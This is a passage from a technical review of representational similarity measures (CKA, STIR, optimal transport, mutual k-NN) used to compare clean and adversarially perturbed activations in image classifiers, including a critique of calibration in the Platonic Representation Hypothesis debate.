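Ismalej and colleagues report that accuracy and geometry can rank the same defences in opposite ways. When each network was tested on the attack it had trained on, the ℓ∞-trained networks lost the least accuracy. But averaged over all three attacks, at the three highest strengths, they had the largest displacement of any defended networks (0.095, 0.153 and 0.233) and the lowest recovery (0.77, 0.55 and 0.30). The FGSM-trained networks had the smallest displacement and the highest recovery.

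Their own tables suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the three attacks change an image by very different amounts at the same nominal strength. At the "High" level, the average change has a Euclidean length of 1.33 for FGSM, 0.76 for ℓ2 and only 0.32 for ℓ∞, so the ℓ∞-trained networks were given a much easier test. The next table gives the results at this level. Its displacements have not been divided by the median distance, which is about 0.03.

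| Network | Accuracy lost to its own attack | Accuracy lost to FGSM | Accuracy lost, mean of three attacks | Displacement under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-trained | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.155 | 0.0044 |
| ℓ2-trained | 0.220 | 0.231 | 0.167 | 0.0051 |
| ℓ∞-trained | 0.089 | 0.378 | 0.262 | 0.0060 |
| Undefended | – | 0.597 | 0.396 | 0.0082 |

When every network faces the same attacks, accuracy and displacement rank them in the same order. The mean accuracy loss over the three attacks gives the same order at "Medium" and "Extreme High" too. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that the tests were unequal and present this as a reason to use geometric scores, but it is at least as good a reason to test all networks on the same attacks. The two measures do differ somewhat in degree. Under the strongest FGSM attack, ℓ∞ training reduced the undefended network's accuracy loss only from 0.856 to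 0.721, but cut its displacement from 0.414 to 0.300.

Ismalej and colleagues measured all these displacements in a three-dimensional embedding, not in the original 64-unit activations. They used M-PHATE, a method for drawing maps of changing data, to place the clean and attacked images together in that space. An appendix also gives scores for the original activations, and these differ considerably from the main results.

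| Network, attack and strength | Recovery, 64 dimensions | Recovery, 3 dimensions | MMD p-value, 64 dimensions | MMD p-value, 3 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, FGSM, Low | 1.000 | 0.783 | 0.918 | 0.123 |
| Undefended, FGSM, High | 0.874 | 0.247 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| ℓ∞-trained, ℓ∞, Low | 1.000 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.974 |
| ℓ∞-trained, ℓ∞, High | 1.000 | 0.837 | 0.997 | 0.218 |

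In the second row, 87% of attacked images are still close to their clean versions in the layer itself, but only 25% are close in the embedding. Someone who saw only the embedding would think the attack had moved most of the images away from their clean versions.

Crowding explains much of the loss. Of 1,000 clean images, about 500 lie within the median distance of a typical image. If the images fill a space of dimension m evenly, about 500 · δ^m lie within δ times that distance. The displacement in the second row is δ = 0.26. In three dimensions, an image moved that far has about nine other clean images at least as close to it as its own clean version, almost enough to push that version out of the nearest ten. In ten dimensions, the expected number is below 0.001. Recovery in a three-dimensional map therefore drops after moves that would not reduce it in the original layer.

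M-PHATE joins each clean image to its attacked version with weight exp(−(d_i/σ)²), where d_i is the distance between the two and σ is the average of these distances. If an attack doubles every d_i, σ doubles too, and the weights don't change. A uniform shift of all the activation vectors would give the same embedding however large the shift. The displacement in the embedding therefore depends on how the images rearrange relative to one another as well as on how far they move.

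The embedding can even reverse a ranking. These are the results for the ℓ2 attack at the highest strength, with the squared MMD multiplied by 1,000:

| Network | Accuracy under attack | Squared MMD, 64 dimensions | Squared MMD, 3 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-trained | 38.9% | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| ℓ2-trained | 49.9% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| ℓ∞-trained | 24.8% | 6.5 | 14.0 |
| Undefended | 9.2% | 15.2 | 20.6 |

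The ℓ∞-trained networks have the smallest shift in distribution in the layer itself, but the largest of the three defended groups in the embedding. The claim that they rank last geometrically therefore depends partly on where one measures the shift. The embedding agrees better with accuracy here, possibly because it reflects rearrangement more than distance, but one case isn't enough to show that it is the better measure.

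Ismalej and colleagues note that their results come from small networks, one simple dataset and single-step attacks. *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (2024) also took measurements from two-dimensional maps. It counted overlapping clean and attacked images in maps of each layer of image classifiers, and found almost no overlap in the last layer. Maps are good for spotting such patterns, but measurements should be computed from the activations.

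### CKA between clean and adversarial inputs

In an earlier study, *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) measured the activations directly to examine whether the way a network learns affects how attacks change its layers. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three methods. Supervised training teaches the network to predict class labels. Contrastive training teaches it, without labels, to give two altered views of the same image similar representations. Supervised contrastive training teaches it to give all images of the same class similar representations.

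Without adversarial training, none of the three methods gave much protection. Attacks of strength 4/255 on the part of the network that produces the representation cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 30.3% after supervised contrastive training, and from 84.3% to 19.6% after contrastive training. Ghofrani and colleagues also computed the CKA between each layer's clean and adversarial activations. Under all three methods, this similarity fell towards the end of the network, but it was much higher after adversarial training.

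One contrastive network still showed a dip in CKA in its intermediate layers after adversarial training, and it was less robust than the other adversarially trained networks. Further adversarial training of the whole network, this time with labels, reduced the dip and improved accuracy under attack. Stronger attacks during training also raised the CKA, especially in late layers.

Ghofrani and colleagues conclude that greater similarity between clean and adversarial representations improves robustness. Their experiments show that similarity and robustness rise together, but adversarial training could produce both without one causing the other. It trains a network to label attacked images correctly, so a late layer that feeds the classifier will tend to represent clean and attacked images similarly. Establishing that similarity improves robustness would require changing the similarity while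 keeping the rest of the training the same.

The low CKA values in late layers mean that the geometry changed, but the cause could be many images moving or only a few, because a few images far from the rest can lower CKA drastically.

### Transport between clean and attacked activations

Within one layer, ordinary optimal transport gives a Wasserstein distance W between the clean and attacked activations, so Gromov-Wasserstein isn't needed. W² is never larger than the mean squared displacement, because matching every input to itself is a permitted plan. The difference between them measures how much of the movement consists of inputs taking each other's places. If images swap places between tight classes, W is near 0 even though the displacement is large. If an attack shifts every activation by the same amount in one direction, W² equals the mean squared displacement.

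No published study appears to make this comparison, or to compute GW or soft matching between the clean and attacked activations of a layer. The existing work is sparse and uses transport for related purposes. Three studies transport summary statistics or the outputs for single inputs:

- *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) compares histograms of the means and variances that a network computes for each batch of images. The Wasserstein distance between benign and malicious batches was low in most layers and jumped in the last few.
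- *Adversarial Examples Detection with Bayesian Neural Network* (2021) uses a network with random weights, which gives a distribution of activations for each input. It measures the Wasserstein distance from this distribution to that of training images in the predicted class, and treats a large distance as a sign of attack.
- *Graph-based methods coupled with specific distributional distances for adversarial attack detection* (2023) describes each input by a graph and compares how the nodes' numbers of links are distributed for benign and adversarial inputs.

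In *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021) train a model with a loss that adds the classification error on attacked images to a transport cost between the model's representations of clean and attacked images. The transport cost is entropy-regularized, so it is generally not 0 for identical sets. They correct this by subtracting half of each set's cost to itself.

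This comes closer to the experiment that Ghofrani and colleagues' conclusion requires, because the loss rewards similarity directly. Bouniot and colleagues report that their networks were more robust than those from earlier defences on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, averaged over a range of attack strengths. However, the transport term ignores which attacked image came from which clean image, so it would be 0 even if the images had merely swapped representations under attack. The loss relies on the classification error to prevent this. The result supports pulling the two distributions together as a training method, but it does not show how well a transport distance would diagnose a finished network.

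The closest use of GW is the detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026). It compares the neighbourhood of one image in a network's representation space with its neighbourhood in pixel space, where each pixel is rounded to a nearby prime number according to a secret key. An attack that changes the pixels slightly should move the image far in the representation space and much less in the pixel space, so the two neighbourhoods should no longer match.

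Their main theorem follows from a short argument. Suppose a share θ of an attacked image's neighbours in representation space lie farther from it than all the rest, with a gap γ between the two groups. By the triangle inequality, any far neighbour is at least γ away from any near one. If no two neighbours in pixel space are more than D apart, and D is smaller than γ, then every plan mismatches these distances by at least γ − D. Such pairs make up 2θ(1 − θ) of all ordered pairs, so

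GW² ≥ 2θ(1 − θ)(γ − D)².

When D exceeds γ, the guarantee is only that GW² is at least 0. Since γ and D come from different spaces, which is larger also depends on how the activations are scaled.

The detector was more than 95% accurate on 12 of 13 attacks against a small image classifier, and 85.7% accurate on blurred images. When the attacker knew the method but not the key, accuracy was between 84% and 90%. GW is only part of the detector. For both near neighbours and class centres, it combines two GW values with a direct comparison of the neighbours' labels. When Kaul and colleagues tested the two scales separately, each reached roughly 65% to 83% accuracy. That test kept GW and the label comparison together, so it does not show how much of the accuracy is due to GW.

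## Two models on the same altered inputs

Comparing one model's activations on clean and attacked inputs shows how an attack changes them, but not whether a second model's activations change in the same way. Two models and two sets of inputs give four activation matrices, X and Y for the ordinary inputs and X′ and Y′ for the altered ones. The usual similarity score compares X with Y. If the two models respond to the same features, X′ and Y′ should also be similar. But the models may respond to different features that happen to occur together in ordinary photographs, and an alteration that separates those features will make X′ and Y′ less similar than X and Y.

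### One attack, several networks

Chen and colleagues ran an early test of this with their graph-based similarity, which compares the links from each input to its nearest neighbours. They trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and attacked one of them, a VGG16, with four standard methods. The attacks were untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as a success. The success rates on the attacked network were 56% for PGD, 54% for Carlini-Wagner, 50% for BIM and 41% for FGSM. They then fed the same images, in batches of 100, to three other networks.

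These three networks were fairly similar to the attacked one at every depth on ordinary images. The similarity was lower on the adversarial images, although Chen and colleagues write that these images fooled the three networks too. They conclude that adversarial images do not transfer by activating the same features in different networks.

That conclusion needs more support. An attack usually moves the activations of the network it targets more than those of any other, so X′ can move away from Y′ while Y′ stays close to Y. Also, about half the images kept their class even in the attacked network, and Chen and colleagues give no success rates for the other three. A cleaner test would compare two of the other networks, since the attack targeted neither.

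Chen and colleagues also compared the representations that the four attacks produced in the VGG16. These were similar in early layers and diverged with depth. In deep layers, representations from different untargeted attacks were more alike than those from different targeted attacks, even though all the targeted attacks aimed at the same class. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that an untargeted attack only weakens the features of the original class, whereas a targeted attack also adds features of the new class, which differ between methods.

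The measure itself could also make scores higher for untargeted attacks, even if both kinds of attack changed the features equally. The graphs link each image to its five nearest neighbours. If a targeted attack succeeds on a whole batch, all 100 images fall into one class, and small differences determine which five of the other 99 are nearest. Two random choices of five from 99 share only 5% of their members on average. After an untargeted attack, the images are still spread over several classes. With ten images in each class, the five nearest come from only nine candidates, and two random choices share 56% on average.

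*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) uses transfer as a similarity score, rating two networks as similar if attacks made on one also work on the other. Across 69 architectures, changing the starting weights or the training settings affected this score less than changing the architecture did. The networks of Chen and colleagues had different starting weights, so one would expect attacks to transfer between them. But the score measures functional similarity, based on what the networks get wrong, and two networks can make the same mistake with different activations.

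### A planted clue

Douglas and Vasheghani Farahani (2020), in *On the Similarity of Deep Learning Representations Across Didactic and Adversarial Examples*, use "adversarial" more loosely, to describe brain scans with the kinds of random noise that MRI scanners produce, rather than noise optimised to fool a network. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network on 1,000 scans, half from people diagnosed with ADHD and half from typically developing adolescents.

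The study compared relevance maps, which mark the parts of an image that contributed most to a decision, rather than activations. Its score multiplies the similarity of two maps in brightness, contrast and structure. Adding noise to every scan hardly affected accuracy. When only some scans were noisy, as might happen if several hospitals contributed data, accuracy followed a W-shaped curve as the share of noisy scans changed. Maps from layer-wise relevance propagation changed less than maps from LIME. Both methods explain the same network, so this difference is in the explanations rather than in what the network represents.

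The "didactic" inputs are more useful here. Douglas and Vasheghani Farahani put a small picture of a panda in the top right corner of scans from people with ADHD and in the top left corner of the others. A network could classify every scan by the panda's position alone. Both kinds of map still gave considerable weight to brain regions, which suggests the network did not rely only on the panda.

If one network used only the panda and another used only the brain, both could give the same answers on these scans and have correlated activations. Moving the panda would reveal the difference. Ordinary photographs also contain features that occur together, but usually nobody has listed them, so an experimenter does not know which ones to alter.

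### Inverted images

Jones's walkthrough *a better index of similarity* (2022) explains inverted images with two imaginary networks, one with a unit that responds to cat ears and one with a unit that responds to cat tails. Most photographs that show a cat's tail also show its ears, so the two units correlate strongly and CKA rates the networks as similar.

To separate the features, one chooses a target image t, say a cat, and a seed image of another class, say a toucan. Gradient descent then alters the seed to find

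min over s of ‖f(s) − f(t)‖,

where f(s) is the first network's activation vector for image s in the layer before the classifier. The search starts from the toucan and makes small changes, so it adds only what brings the representation closer to the cat's. For the tail network, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail and no cat's ears. Feeding it to both networks activates the tail unit but not the ear unit. Repeating this for many pairs of images gives a dataset that keeps the features the first network uses and scrambles the others.

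Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, used this method to compare networks of different architectures. Across nine architectures trained on ImageNet, the average CKA between two networks was 0.67 on ordinary images and much lower on inverted images. They conclude that comparing networks on ordinary images greatly overstates their similarity.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) shows examples of inverted images for networks without adversarial training. Unlike the toucan with a tail, these images look almost exactly like the seed. A barely visible change is enough to give a picture of one thing the representation of another. This is an adversarial attack on the representation instead of the output. A low score on such images shows that the second network does not respond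 to the same faint patterns as the first, but the two may still respond to the same visible features, such as ears and tails.

According to *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior* (2019), images with similar representations also have similar content in robust models, but not in standard ones. Inverting a robust model therefore produces images that show parts of the target. In one example from Klabunde and colleagues, the target is a fish against a dark background, and the inverted images show its fins and texture but not the background.

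### Shared invariances

*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) uses inverted images to study a different question. Studies of robustness usually test whether a network ignores changes that people do not notice. Nanda and colleagues use another network as the reference instead of people. They look for images that the reference network represents almost identically, and test whether the other network also represents them alike.

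For each ordinary image, they start from random pixels and optimise until the first network's activations nearly match those for the original. If Y holds the second network's activations for the originals and Y′ its activations for the inverted images, their score is

STIR = average of CKA(Y, Y′),

taken over several sets of inverted images. The name stands for "similarity through inverted representations". STIR compares a network with itself, as in the previous section, but the other network determines how the inputs change.

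The walkthrough describes STIR and the score of Jones and colleagues as the same metric, but the formulas differ. Jones and colleagues compare the two networks on the inverted images, which is CKA(X′, Y′). Inversion makes X′ almost equal to X, so treating CKA as the cosine of an angle relates the two scores. The angle between X′ and Y′ is at most the sum of the angles between X and Y (ordinary CKA) and between Y and Y′ (STIR), and at least their difference. With an ordinary CKA of 0.967 and a STIR of 0.605, for example, the score of Jones and colleagues could be between about 0.38 and 0.79. If STIR is 1, their score equals the ordinary CKA, which may be low.

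Nanda and colleagues argue that no score computed from ordinary activations can measure shared invariance, because one has to change the inputs to see which changes a network ignores. A measure of shared invariance also needs to depend on which network is the reference. A network that gives the same output for every input has all the invariances of any other network, but a network whose output varies does not have all of the first network's invariances. CKA cannot show this difference because it gives the same score whichever network is the reference.

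They used 1,000 images to test pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. The robust networks had been trained on attacks with a Euclidean length of up to 1. For the worst-case score, they also optimized the inverted images to push the second network's representations as far as possible from the originals.

| Network used for inversion | Network tested | CKA, ordinary images | STIR | Worst-case STIR | Same prediction on inverted images |
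|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 0.085 and 0.064 | 52% and 35% |
| Robust | Robust | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 0.096 and 0.078 | 89% and 90% |
| Standard | Robust | 0.536 | 0.405 | 0.054 | 14% |
| Robust | Standard | 0.536 | 0.509 | 0.070 | 56% |

The first two rows give both directions for each pair. CKA is slightly higher for the two standard networks than for the two robust ones, but STIR clearly separates the two pairs. The standard networks look nearly identical on ordinary images, but they often produce different outputs for altered images that one of them represents almost the same way as the originals.

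The last column is a useful check because it does not depend on CKA. It also shows an asymmetry in the mixed pair: the networks agree on 56% of the robust network's inverted images but only 14% of the standard network's. This is consistent with how the images look. A standard network's inverted image needs only faint patterns, which a robust network is trained not to respond to, while a robust network's inverted image contains visible parts of the original.

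On images made by inverting a robust network, another robust network had a STIR of about 0.94, while the standard network's was only 0.509. The two robust networks must share something that the standard network lacks. Even if the inverted images contain recognisable objects, that can't explain the whole result, because any second network might recognise them.

The worst-case STIR is below 0.1 in every row. Even for two robust networks with an average STIR of about 0.94, a deliberate search finds images that one network represents like the originals and the other does not. Nanda and colleagues set the worst case aside because it is near zero for every pair and so does not help to compare them, but it may be the relevant number for someone who expects an attacker.

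STIR between corresponding layers fell with depth in standard networks but stayed high throughout in robust ones. Robust networks of different architectures also had high scores. But when Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with three methods (ordinary adversarial training, TRADES and MART) to similar accuracy on clean and attacked images, the scores between methods were only about 0.5. Similarly robust networks can therefore be insensitive to different changes in the input. Networks from ordinary adversarial training and TRADES were closer to each other than either was to those from MART.

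### The claim that robust models converge

Jones and colleagues found that networks of different architectures became more alike as they became more robust. A more robust network was also more similar to other networks, including non-robust ones. The researchers conclude that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations. If they are right, a researcher could study one robust network in detail and apply the findings to all the others.

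Klabunde and colleagues re-examined this claim because most of the evidence came from CKA and from one dataset, ImageNet. They added three measures: the Procrustes score, the Jaccard overlap of the ten nearest neighbours, and representation topology divergence (RTD), which compares how inputs merge into groups. They added two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100, which contains 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In each comparison, both models had the same training data and the same attack strength ε, measured as Euclidean length.

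| Dataset | Architectures | ε in training | Similarity on ordinary images | Similarity on inverted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 7 | 0 to 3 | rises with robustness on all four measures | rises |
| ImageNet100 | 4 | 0 to 3 | high, but only Jaccard overlap correlates significantly with robustness | rises |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 0 to 1 | lower, and only Jaccard overlap correlates significantly with robustness | rises |

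On ImageNet all four scores show the trend, so it does not depend on CKA. Rotating, scaling or translating a representation leaves all four unchanged, but they react differently to other changes, so their agreement strengthens the evidence for the trend. On the other two datasets, the trend for ordinary images mostly disappears. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that the data matter as well as the robustness.

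Their evidence against the claim differs in strength between the two datasets. Four architectures give only six pairs at each level of robustness, and the ImageNet100 models were already similar without adversarial training, so their similarity had little room to rise. On CIFAR-10, the networks' accuracy on clean images ranged from 57.5% to 86.1% at ε = 1, compared with 81.5% to 94.2% without adversarial training. Models that differ this much in accuracy may well have different representations, even if well-trained robust models would converge. Repeating the comparison with robust CIFAR-10 models of roughly equal accuracy would help.

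The rise on inverted images appears in all three datasets, but it is harder to interpret. As ε increases, the inverted images change from near-copies of the seed to pictures with visible parts of the target. Models at different levels of robustness are therefore compared on different images, and high similarity is easier to reach on the images from higher ε. STIR suggests that this doesn't fully explain the rise, because robust and standard networks still differed on the same robust inversions. Testing every pair on one fixed set of inverted images could show how much of the rise is real.

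Klabunde and colleagues also trained all their robust models by the same method. Since STIR scores are low between models trained by different methods, some of the convergence on ImageNet may come from the shared training method rather than from robustness.

It is also unclear what robust models have in common. Kvinge, Jorgenson and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames on Data Manifolds*, followed sets of very small changes to an image through a network's layers. For each set they computed the stable rank,

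r = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁²,

where the σs are the singular values of the matrix of changes, largest first. It is close to 1 if a layer squeezes all the changes into one direction, and higher if it keeps them distinct. A standard ResNet50 quickly compressed random noise but kept meaningful changes, such as a small rotation or a shift in brightness, distinct until the final layer. With stronger adversarial training, models preserved more of the noise directions and fewer of the meaningful ones. (The stable rank does not depend on the size of the changes, so a robust model can keep noise directions distinct and still respond weakly to all of them.)

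This suggests that robust models may have similar representations simply because they all stay closer to the arrangement of the raw pixels, which is the same for every network. This is speculation, but it would be easy to check by comparing each model's representations with the pixels.

### Why robust models disagree more

Robust models do not converge completely. Klabunde and colleagues found that on ordinary images, the share of identical predictions fell as robustness rose, and the predicted probabilities did not converge either.

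Part of the fall in agreement comes from lower accuracy. Averaged over the seven ImageNet architectures, accuracy drops from 75.6% at ε = 0 to 63.0% at ε = 3. Two models with 75.6% accuracy must agree on at least 51% of the images, because their correct answers have to overlap that much. At 63.0%, the minimum is only 26%. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 57% of the images at the higher accuracy and 40% at the lower. In a hypothetical case where agreement fell from 80% to 72%, it would move from 59% to 62% of the way between the minimum and 100%.

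Klabunde and colleagues report in an appendix that the actual agreement rose relative to the possible range. They note that the theoretical minimum is unlikely, since it requires correct answers to overlap as little as possible. They also show that the models could have agreed much more than they did. The results are therefore evidence against full convergence, but they do not show that robust models learn increasingly different things.

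Klabunde and colleagues next looked for the source of the disagreement in the most robust ImageNet models. An average score might hide images that the models represent differently, so they computed similarity separately for images with matching and differing predictions. The models' representations were more similar on images with differing predictions according to CKA, the Procrustes score and RTD. They were less similar only according to Jaccard overlap, where the medians differed by less than one neighbour in ten.

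They do not explain this surprising result, but disagreement need not lower the scores. Suppose two models both map the inputs a, b and c to 0, 1 and 3. One classifier puts the boundary between its two classes at 0.9 and the other at 1.1. The representations are identical, but the classifiers disagree about b. Models are likely to disagree about images close to a boundary, such as a dog that looks like a wolf, and can do so while placing those images in the same position.

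That doesn't explain why the scores were higher. CKA and the Procrustes score tend to rise when there are few images relative to the number of units, so the size of the two groups may have contributed. Group size would not explain the RTD result, because RTD uses samples of 500 images by default. Whatever the cause, a high similarity score for a group of images did not guarantee that the models would classify them alike.

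The remaining possible cause was the classifier, the last layer, which turns a representation into a prediction. Klabunde and colleagues replaced it with a new linear layer in each of the most robust ImageNet models and trained only that layer for 30 epochs on ordinary images. The new classifiers were less accurate than the originals and somewhat less robust, which would normally reduce agreement. But they agreed with one another more than the original classifiers did, and more than the classifiers of standard models did. The exception was pairs that included ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed poorly.

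Klabunde and colleagues suspect that the original classifiers did not have enough time to converge. Earlier work found that layers near the input settle first, so a classifier may receive stable representations only towards the end of training. The new classifiers received stable representations from the start.

Agreement may also have risen because the original classifiers learned from attacked images, while the new ones learned from ordinary images like those used in the agreement test. Training new classifiers on attacked images would show which difference mattered. Klabunde and colleagues also retrained classifiers only for robust models. If standard models gained as much from the same treatment, the result would be weak evidence about robustness. The result does show that the robust representations contain enough common information for simple classifiers to agree more often than the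 original ones did.

### Perturbing the representation directly

All of these experiments alter the input, but one can also perturb one model's activations and test whether the same perturbation works in another. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that such perturbations transfer only if the two models' representations are geometrically aligned, whereas altered inputs can transfer without that alignment.

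Their proof uses two networks that compute the same function. For input x, the first has the activation vector φ(x) and the weight vector w, and its output is w · φ(x). The second has the activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw. The two changes cancel, so every altered input has the same effect on both outputs. But adding the same vector δ to each network's activations changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation and δ is the most damaging perturbation of a given length for the first network, the change in the second output averages 0 and its typical size is 1/√H of the change in the first, where H is the number of units, or about 4% for 512 units.

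Gupta and colleagues got similar results with ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. Perturbations of the images transferred well between networks. Perturbations of the activations fooled the network they were optimised for but mostly failed on the others, with some success in the first layer. Language models showed the same pattern. Perturbations of the representation did transfer between vision-language models when the geometries of their representations were similar enough.

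Unlike most similarity scores, transfer is sensitive to rotation. Two representations that differ only by a rotation have a CKA of 1 and a Procrustes distance and GW of 0, but a perturbation made in one will usually fail in the other. A failed transfer may therefore mean only that the networks use different axes. To allow for this, one can find the rotation that best aligns the two representations and apply it to the perturbation before transferring it. In the proof, adding Q⁻¹δ instead of δ restores the full effect.

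In another respect the test is weaker, because a perturbation transfers whenever w · Qδ is close to w · δ, which depends only on the direction that affects the output. The two networks could arrange the inputs quite differently in every other direction. Successful transfer is evidence that they share the directions that matter for that prediction. Testing perturbations towards many classes would cover more of the geometry.

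## When a high score is evidence of shared structure

Suppose two models have a CKA of 0.8 on the same thousand photographs. To conclude that they encode the same structure, one has to accept four premises:

- Unrelated models would have scored lower.
- The score would have been lower if the structure had differed.
- The result would hold on other inputs.
- Models with the same geometry hold the same information, or can put it to the same use.

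Any of these can be false while the other three are true. All four matter in the current argument over whether large models converge. The argument stems from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' proposal that increasingly capable models approach a shared representation of reality, even if one learns from images and another from text. Their main evidence was that, on 1,024 pictures and texts from Wikipedia, stronger language models share more nearest neighbours with vision models.

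### What unrelated models score

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) objected in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is width. CKA compares two tables of inner products, and each table includes the product of every input with itself, which is always positive. In a wide layer with random activations, different inputs lie nearly at right angles, so these diagonal entries dominate both tables and make them look alike even when the layers are unrelated.

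For two unrelated layers of d random, independent units and n inputs, the expected CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs that is 0.09 for 100 units, 0.5 for 1,000 and 0.8 for 4,000. Real layers use fewer directions than they have units, and Shi and colleagues give the exact average over all shuffles of one model's inputs:

average CKA after shuffling = √(D_X · D_Y)/(n − 1),

where D is the participation ratio, the estimate of how many directions a layer really uses. With D = 25 in both layers and 1,000 inputs, the average is only 0.025.

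Width also inflates the score of related layers. Suppose two layers share a signal that would give a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the measured CKA is about 0.63 for layers of 1,000 random units and 0.85 for layers of 4,000. The measured value approaches 1 as the width grows.

The other reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Even if all the layers are unrelated, the best of many scores is higher than the average one. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 4 would be about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 16,384 (two models with 128 layers each) would be about four above it. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effect is smaller in real models, but it still raises the best score more for deeper models.

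Mutual k-NN has a much lower baseline, k/(n − 1), which does not depend on the width. For k = 10 and n = 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.01.

### Permutation calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with the shuffling procedure that You and colleagues later adopted. They use the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as a threshold, then rescale so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. When they report the best score over all layers, they apply each shuffle to every layer and take the best score again.

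If the pairing carried no information, the real order of the inputs would be just another random order, so it would beat the threshold at most 5% of the time. This guarantee needs no assumption about how activations are distributed. The rescaling makes sense too. In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, subtracting the chance level from 0.63 and rescaling gives (0.63 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.25, and the same calculation for 4,000 units gives (0.85 − 0.8)/0.2 = 0.25. (The method subtracts the 95th percentile, which is slightly above the average, so it gives slightly less.)

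Calibration can remove almost all of a high raw score. In one test, Gröger and colleagues replaced the inner products in CKA with a similarity that drops to almost zero unless two inputs are very close together. Each input then resembled only itself, and the raw scores between image and language models were close to 1.0, but the calibrated scores were close to 0.

They then repeated the Platonic comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models. The table shows the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models. (The Procrustes figures come from only four of the vision models.)

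| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

From this they proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which says that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because models with the same distances must have the same neighbours, but models with the same neighbours can have different distances. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models still scored significantly above chance on CKA, which measures global similarity, as well as on mutual k-NN. The growth of CKA with capability largely disappeared, though a correlation of 0.45 remained.

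### Can calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues argue that calibrating the best score over layers can itself produce this result. The layers with the highest chance level tend to set the threshold, and they need not be the layers that gave the best score. Suppose a small language model has a best CKA of 0.40 and a larger one 0.50, each at a layer where chance is 0.10. Calibrated at those layers, the scores rise from 0.33 to 0.44. But if the larger model has another layer where chance is 0.35, its calibrated maximum is (0.50 − 0.35)/0.65 = 0.23, and the trend reverses.

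Something like this happened with the LLaMA-1 models, where calibration changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

When a study reports the highest score across layers, comparing it with the highest scores from shuffled data helps determine whether two models are related at all. Without that comparison, deeper models have an unfair advantage. But the calibrated maximum may not fairly measure how strongly the models are related, and the dispute is about trends in that strength. Choosing the layers beforehand, or choosing them on one half of the inputs and scoring them on the other, avoids this problem.

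The debiased CKA row in the table is hard to explain on either account. This version leaves out the diagonal entries, so its average after shuffling is 0. Shi and colleagues prove that with 1,024 inputs, the shuffled values for one pair of layers have a standard deviation of only 0.0014. Even the highest score among several hundred layer pairs should rarely exceed about 0.01 by chance, and subtracting so little should barely change how the models rank. Yet the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. Perhaps the raw scores differed so little between models that even a small subtraction changed the ranking. Until someone explains this row, the case against global convergence is weaker than it appears from the table.

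The neighbourhood result has held up better, since You and colleagues reproduced it. Their spanning trees add little to it, because about 88% of the tree links shared by a vision model and a language model only join an input to its nearest neighbour, as Shi and colleagues found. There are more of the remaining shared links than chance would predict, but nobody has shown that their number increases with model size.

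### What a shuffle leaves out

Shuffling destroys every connection between the two sets of inputs, so even two untrained networks would often score above this baseline, because they already place similar photographs close together. Gröger and colleagues fed the same inputs to unrelated random networks and got calibrated scores of zero, but their inputs were random vectors, which lack the near-duplicates and categories found in photographs. Showing that training produced the similarity requires a comparison with the score between untrained networks of the same architectures. The problem is smaller when one model receives images and the other text, because pixels and words have no such resemblance before training.

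A stricter shuffle tests a more specific claim. If photographs come from ten classes, shuffling them only within each class keeps the classes matched, so a score above this baseline shows that the models share structure beyond the categories. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for a related reason. Their guarantee fails when inputs in the same group depend on one another.

### Why row shuffling fails for Gromov-Wasserstein

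Permutation calibration cannot work for GW, because shuffling the inputs does not change its value. Every shuffled score equals the real one, so the threshold does too, and the calibrated score is 0 with a p-value of 1, even if the two models are identical.

GW itself does not change when the rows are shuffled, but a solver might return a different value after each shuffle, depending on how good a plan it found. A test based on these values can look significant. For example, if the solver always starts by matching row i to row i, it starts from the true pairing on the real data and from a wrong one on the shuffled data, so it may stop at a worse plan after every shuffle.

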